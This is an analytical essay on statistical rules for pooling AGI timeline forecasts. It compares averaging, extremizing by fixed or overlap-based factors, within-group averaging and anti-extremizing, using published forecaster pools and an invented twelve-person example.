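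The regularized rule did worse than a plain average of normal scores when nearly all the members of a pooled group had worked in the same team. Teammates had already exchanged what they knew, so most of their remaining disagreement was noise, but the rule always treats some of it as private information. For superforecasters, no pooling rule that works without past results was significantly better than averaging. This is in slight tension with the small gain from extremizing in the test on 44 superforecasters and with the best factor of 1.72 in Alur and colleagues' data, but a benefit that small is easy to miss.

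To find out why AGI forecasters disagree, an organisation could ask each of them separately for their starting probability, the evidence they relied on and how much it changed their estimate. It could also repeat the question after a few weeks with little news and see how much each forecaster's answer changed. Some extremizing would be justified if the forecasters cited different evidence, but differences in starting probabilities or changes in answers without news would not support it.

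### An error that everyone shares

The regularized rule reduced bias at long horizons for a reason that may not apply to AGI. In the study, "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and change happened on about a fifth of the questions. Untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of change. With a bias of 0.46, someone who knew only the base rate would say 33% when the right answer was 19%. Most forecasts were too close to 50%, so moving them away from 50% happened to correct a shared error.

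When the shared error points away from 50%, extremizing magnifies it. Suppose the forecasters' evidence supports log-odds of t on average, and every forecast is off by the same amount b. Averaging leaves the error at b, and extremizing from 50% gives

extremized log-odds = d × (t + b) = d × t + d × b

If d is the right factor for the group's private evidence, d × t is the correct pooled forecast and the error is d × b. An error of −0.5 becomes −0.87 with d = 1.73. If instead the forecasters all used the same evidence, the correct forecast is t, so extremizing also overstates the evidence by (d − 1) × t. The next table shows the combined effect for forecasters who share all their evidence and are all too low by 0.5 in log-odds:

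| The evidence supports | Everyone says | Extremized with d = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% |
| 80% | 71% | 82% |

In the bottom row, the overstated evidence roughly cancels the shared error, so the extremized forecast is nearly right by accident. In the top row, the two errors add together. The top row matches the 2022 pool for AGI by 2030, which extremizing lowered from 21% to 9%. If those five forecasters were all too low by 0.5 in log-odds, their evidence supported about 30%.

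The choice of starting probability matters here too. If the error was already in the probability that everyone started from, and the pooler extremizes from that same probability, the error stays at b. This is because the formula multiplies only the distance between the pool and the starting probability, and an error present in both doesn't change that distance.

Satopää, Jensen and colleagues recommend removing bias before combining forecasts, so that the combining step doesn't have to correct for it. Satopää and colleagues leave bias removal to other research. For AGI, removing bias is the harder step because it requires estimating the bias, b.

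### Have AI forecasters been too cautious?

The best evidence on the direction of a shared error comes from shorter-range forecasts of AI progress. In October 2026, Todd reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The main exception was company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

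Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

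His explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many others made the same compromise with the same data, they would have erred in the same direction without copying each other.

Todd informally compared selected predictions with what happened, and didn't apply a common scoring rule to all the groups. Some of his own predictions were remarks in an article rather than formal forecasts. The measures are also closely related. One acceleration in AI progress could push mathematics, programming and revenue past their forecasts at once, so there are far fewer independent tests than measures. Some forecasts also held up, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

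Other groups made different errors. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated performance on a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual) and underestimated AI company revenue by nearly half, but they overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

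A wider mix of forecasters doesn't guarantee that such errors cancel. On the resolved questions of the 2022 existential-risk tournament, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Individual forecasters also did no better than rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

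Todd's results don't give an estimate of b that a pooler could use to raise every AGI forecast, because a benchmark score that arrives three years early doesn't translate into any particular change in the log-odds of AGI by 2035. Erdil could accept all the misses and keep his dates, because he doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. Todd also says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so a pooler who raised his current forecasts to allow for those mistakes would be correcting them twice.

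## Rules for pooling AGI forecasts compared on one example

Nobody has measured how much evidence or error AGI forecasts share, so a pooler has to choose a rule without knowing which correction the forecasts need. She can leave the pooled forecast unchanged, extremize it by a fixed factor, or set the factor from an estimate of the shared evidence. She can also average forecasts within groups that share a source and then extremize between the groups, or move the pooled forecast back toward the starting probability.

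Suppose twelve people forecast AGI by the end of 2030. Eight of them rely on the same trend chart and say 60%. Three use economic base rates, such as how rarely growth has sped up sharply in the past, and say 15%. One is an insider at an AI company and says 80%. (All these forecasts are invented.) The log-odds are 0.405, −1.735 and 1.386, so

average log-odds = (8 × 0.405 − 3 × 1.735 + 1.386) / 12 = −0.048

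which is a probability of 49%. None of the twelve believes anything close to that. The arithmetic mean is 50%, and the median is 60% because the chart readers are a majority.

| Rule | Factor | With a 50% start | With a 10% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extremizing | 1 | 49% | 49% |
| Fixed factor | 1.73 | 48% | 82% |
| Factor set by estimated overlap | 1.32 | 48% | 66% |
| Average within groups, extremize between them | 1.5 | 51% | 75.5% |
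| Average within groups, pull back toward the start | 0.8 | 50% | 40% |

The factors of 1.32 and 1.5 are for the case where people with the same source share all their evidence and people with different sources share half. They come from the formula for γ, the effective number of forecasters, in a model that uses normal scores. Multiplying log-odds by γ is a close approximation here, since using normal scores would give 75% instead of 75.5%.

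The five rules give results within about three percentage points of each other when the starting probability is 50%, because extremizing multiplies the pooled forecast's distance from 50%, which is almost zero in this case. The spread grows to 42 points when the starting probability is 10%.

### The case for leaving the pool alone

The theoretical case for averaging forecasts without extremizing is strongest when forecasters have nearly the same evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* explains that, in the partial-information model, an average gives shared evidence the right weight and private evidence too little. Averaging therefore loses little when there is little private evidence.

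Simon M makes a more practical argument. He wrote on the EA Forum that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts are public, and even less when they come from a betting market, because public forecasts are less independent. Sevilla's *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* links to Simon M's case against extremizing.

Two people watch separate flips of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and both see heads. If neither hears the other's forecast, both put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, and the right extremizing factor is 2. If the first person instead announces 2/3 before the second answers, the second combines that with her own flip and says 4/5, or 80%, which is the correct pooled forecast. The log-odds average of their two forecasts is 74%, and the factor needed to reach 80% is only 4/3. If the first person then hears her forecast and revises his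 own to 4/5, the factor is 1.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two people with the same starting beliefs soon come close to agreement if they keep exchanging estimates. Their shared estimate may still be inaccurate, because people can agree before they have combined everything they know.

Simon M also cited Metaculus's own measure, by which its users were 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident afterwards. A factor fitted to old questions would therefore correct for underconfidence that had mostly disappeared. Sevilla still thought extremizing had about a 70% chance of winning on the next 100 questions. Simon M replied that a factor repeatedly refitted to the previous 100 questions had done only marginally better over the last 200 or so, and offered to bet against him at those odds.

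For AGI, the argument from public forecasts is only partly convincing. People who see a published forecast of 60% don't necessarily see the reasons behind it, and extremizing by a factor of about 1.5 improved the Metaculus pool even though its users could see the pooled forecast. If the twelve forecasters had all seen one another's numbers and still ranged from 15% to 80%, they would clearly not be treating those numbers as evidence, as the coin watchers do. Most likely they would distrust one another's methods, which is no reason to extremize either.

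### Two published AGI pools

Samotsvety (2023) pooled eight members' forecasts without extremizing. Their forecasts for AGI by 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, with a mean of 31% and a log-odds average of 30%. Extremizing the log-odds average with d = 1.73 would have lowered it to 19% with a starting probability of 50%, or raised it to 53% with a starting probability of 10%.

There were good reasons not to extremize the pooled forecast. The forecasters had met to discuss their predictions, and most had at least skimmed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, which the group had gone through section by section in weekly meetings. Samotsvety also warned that members interested in AI might have been more likely to take part, and that the group's track record came mostly from questions that resolved within a year. In an earlier round, the group had reported a separate pool for the five of its eleven forecasters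 who weren't heavily involved in effective altruism before joining. Their pooled chance of AGI within 20 years was 26%, compared with 32% for all eleven. This comparison is a useful check on shared background, though five people are too few to estimate the size of the difference with much confidence.

Even without extremizing, the way the forecasts were processed changed the result. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the same eight forecasts in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* on the EA Forum, where David Atkinson described how he had pooled them again for Epoch AI. He fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves in log-odds. With no new evidence, the chance by 2030 fell from 30% to 28%, and the chance by 2100 rose from 82% to 89%.

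Epoch AI took a weighted average of the probabilities from five quantitative models, treating each model's weight as the chance that its assumptions were right. For five judgement-based forecasts, it took a weighted average of the log-odds instead. It didn't extremize either pool. The pooled probability of AGI by 2050 was 27% for the models and 57% for the judgement-based forecasts.

Epoch AI averaged the weights chosen by eight staff members, who disagreed widely. They gave Cotra's personal forecast between 5% and 47% of the weight, and those who trusted her biological anchors model tended to give her forecast more. On average, Samotsvety and Metaculus together received 63%. Grouping the forecasts by source gives a similar result to Epoch AI's weights. Cotra, Karnofsky and the AI Impacts survey can count as one group, since Karnofsky relied on Cotra's model and on an earlier round of the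 survey. With Metaculus and Samotsvety as one group each, the pool gives 24%, 57% and 86% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, compared with 25%, 57% and 88% under Epoch AI's weights and 21%, 53% and 86% under equal weights.

Epoch AI also described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming", which suggests using the models' pool as the starting probability, though it didn't do so. Extremizing the pooled judgements away from the models' 8%, with d = 1.73, would have raised the chance by 2030 from 25% to 47%. Cotra's model would then have helped set the starting probability, and her forecast, which was derived from that model, would have counted as evidence for moving away from it.

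### The case for a fixed factor

A pooler who fixes the extremizing factor in advance can't keep adjusting it to get the answer she wants. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla recommends Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for roughly this reason. Alur and colleagues built the same factor into their AI forecaster to avoid tuning the system to one set of questions.

They also found that extremizing helped most when the original forecast was between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, and they warn that it helps only if the forecast is already on the correct side of 50%. The pool of twelve is at 49%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.73 with a 50% start lowers it to 48%. If two more people had read the trend chart, the pool would have been just above 50% and extremizing would have raised it.

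Starting from a probability of 10%, the fixed factor gives 82%, which is higher than any of the twelve forecasts, including the insider's. A pooled forecast can justifiably be higher than every individual forecast, as when two people each see a different coin flip land heads. But eight of the twelve forecasters saw the same chart, and a pooler who knows that doesn't need a factor designed for someone who knows nothing about the overlap.

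### Setting the factor from overlap

If the pooler knows how much evidence forecasters share, she can choose an extremizing factor to match. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) simulates two forecasters and confirms the factors from the coin example, 1 for a shared observation and 2 for independent evidence. When the forecasters share half their evidence, the best factor is between 1 and 2, but even then the pooled forecast does worse than the forecast of someone who saw all the evidence.

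The simulations also show why a factor fitted to outcomes can be misleading. When both forecasters were underconfident, the best factor was 4. When one doubled her log-odds and the other halved his, no single factor could correct both, and separate weights improved the score by 0.380, compared with 0.280 for the best single factor. A similar problem would arise if the chart readers were overconfident and the insider too cautious.

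With enough questions, a pooler can estimate overlap from the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues did this for 100 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project and found that their information was quite diverse, even though 31 were superforecasters working in five teams. On average, the superforecasters used an estimated 80% of the available information. Overlap between such well-informed people can't be low, because two people who each use 80% of the information must share at least three quarters of what they use.

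On a single AGI question, the same approach can fail badly, as it did for the five forecasts from 2022. For the twelve forecasts, the formulas that infer overlap from disagreement give λ = 0, even though eight of the forecasters used the same chart. The formulas also imply that the group has more than three times the total information available.

The pooler can do better by asking forecasters what evidence they used. The twelve forecasters form 66 pairs, 31 within groups and 35 between groups. If overlap is complete within groups and half between them, the average overlap is 0.73, and the formula gives γ = 1.32. With a starting probability of 10%, the pooled forecast becomes 66%. This is more defensible than 82%, but the chart still gets two thirds of the weight because eight of the twelve forecasters happened to read it.

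### Averaging within groups first

Grouping gives each source equal weight. The three groups' forecasts are 60%, 15% and 80%, and their log-odds average is 50.5%. With an overlap of 0.5 between groups, γ = 3/(2 × 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The twelve people therefore count as 1.5 independent forecasters when pooled by group, compared with 1.32 when each person has equal weight, so grouping makes better use of the same evidence.

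The group average also depends less on how many forecasters happen to be recruited from each group. If five more economists joined and all said 15%, the ordinary log-odds average would fall from 49% to 37%. The group average would stay at 50.5%, as it should if the newcomers brought no new evidence.

The idea has some theoretical support. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) represents a group of experts as a table with a row for each expert and a column for each piece of evidence, where a 1 means the expert saw that evidence. The eight chart readers would have identical rows. Averaging their forecasts gives 60%, which satisfies the rule Neyman lists as unanimity preservation, that if all the experts agree, the pool should agree with them. Extremizing breaks this rule, which is correct when one doctor read a scan and another read a blood test,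 but wrong when eight doctors read the same scan.

Real chart readers would differ a little. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which studies groups of AI forecasters, splits each one's error into a part caused by public evidence and a part caused by private evidence:

error = ρ × public error + (1 − ρ) × private error

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the two kinds of error are independent and equally variable. A single forecaster's squared error is then 0.68 on average. Averaging eight forecasters reduces it to 0.645, only about 5% less, so counting the group as one forecaster is nearly right. At ρ = 1, the other seven forecasters add nothing, and discussion can only reinforce the view they all already share.

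Someone has to choose the overlap between groups, however, and with a 10% start the choice matters a great deal. An overlap of 0.2 gives 93%, and an overlap of 0.9 gives 54%. It may be easier to ask what someone would say who knew only the evidence that all three groups have in common. If the groups' remaining evidence is independent, the pooler can add their log-odds and subtract the common evidence twice, so that it counts once instead of three times:

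pooled log-odds = sum of the three groups' log-odds − 2 × log-odds from the common evidence

The answer of 75.5% is right if the common evidence alone would support 37%. If it would support 45%, the pool should be 61%.

The grouping is also open to dispute, because the insider may have drawn on the trend chart too. If she belongs with the chart readers, there are only two groups, and their average before any extremizing falls from 50.5% to 35%.

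If the economists are reporting a starting probability, the others may have begun from similar base rates and then added evidence about AI. In that case the 15% doesn't belong in the average, and the remaining two groups average 71%. Before using this rule, the pooler should ask the economists whether they looked at recent AI progress and found it unconvincing, or left it out.

### Pulling the pool back

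Anti-extremizing makes the most sense for forecasters with a record of overconfidence or a lot of random error. Peng and colleagues' pairs of older AI models needed factors between 0.65 and 0.85, so 0.8 isn't unreasonable, and under Lichtendahl and colleagues' model, some combinations of forecasts should be anti-extremized. Neither group recommends a fixed factor of 0.8 for AGI forecasts.

In the example, a factor of 0.8 with a starting probability of 10% lowers the group average from 50.5% to 40%. This correction could be right if the chart readers had treated a short run of progress as a reliable trend. A pooler who makes it needs evidence that the forecasters gave too little weight to the starting probability. Samotsvety reported that some of its members still gave substantial weight to base-rate arguments, including the same kind of formula that turns years without AGI into a starting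 probability. Pulling their pool back toward such a starting probability would count those arguments twice. Recent forecasts of AI progress also give little support for the correction, since superforecasters and experts have more often expected too little progress than too much.

### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose 49% is right and the pooler publishes 82%. Her expected log score, where lower is better, is worse by

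0.49 × ln(0.49/0.82) + 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.18) ≈ 0.28

If 82% is right and she publishes 49%, her expected log score is about 0.24 worse (calculated from unrounded probabilities). Her expected Brier score is 0.11 worse whether she publishes 49% when 82% is right or 82% when 49% is right. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so a general preference for caution doesn't determine which forecast she should publish. The log score for 82% is 0.52 better than for 49% if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 1.05 worse if it doesn't, so 82% is the better forecast only if the right probability is above about 67%.

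A pooler who can't choose between the two answers could treat them as rival assumptions and take their arithmetic mean, as Epoch AI did with its models. If both seem equally likely to be right, the mean is 65%. The loss from publishing 65% is about 0.06 if 49% was right and 0.07 if 82% was, far less than the loss from publishing one answer when the other was right. However, 65% looks like an ordinary forecast, so readers can't tell that it comes from a disagreement about the starting probability.

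### What to publish with the number

Samotsvety published all eight forecasts under anonymous labels, with the exact definition of AGI and several ways of combining them, so readers can pool them again by another rule. It also noted that its 2030 forecast depended a good deal on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and that AGI by then would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict. Readers could not have learned this from the pooled number alone. Epoch AI published each staff member's weights, so readers who trust Cotra less can see how much difference that makes.

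Sevilla suggests reporting the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For the twelve invented forecasts, these percentiles are 15%, 60% and 60%, which leaves out the insider's forecast. Listing every forecast is better when a group is this small.

Neither organisation recorded which sources each forecaster relied on most, which would probably be the most useful addition for deciding whether to extremize. The pooler should also report whether forecasters had seen one another's numbers before answering, because the argument from public forecasts depends on it. If they hadn't, she can ask each forecaster to predict the others' average. Frongillo and colleagues show that when everyone shares one signal and also has private ones, a single extra question is enough to combine all the information optimally.

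A pooler should always publish the unextremized pool, and state the starting probability and the extremizing factor beside any adjusted figure. For the twelve forecasters, she might publish 49% as the plain pool and 50.5% as the group average, then add that a starting probability of 10% and an overlap of 0.5 between groups would raise the group average to 75.5%. She should say that the overlap is her own guess, and that guesses of 0.9 and 0.2 would give 54% and 93%.
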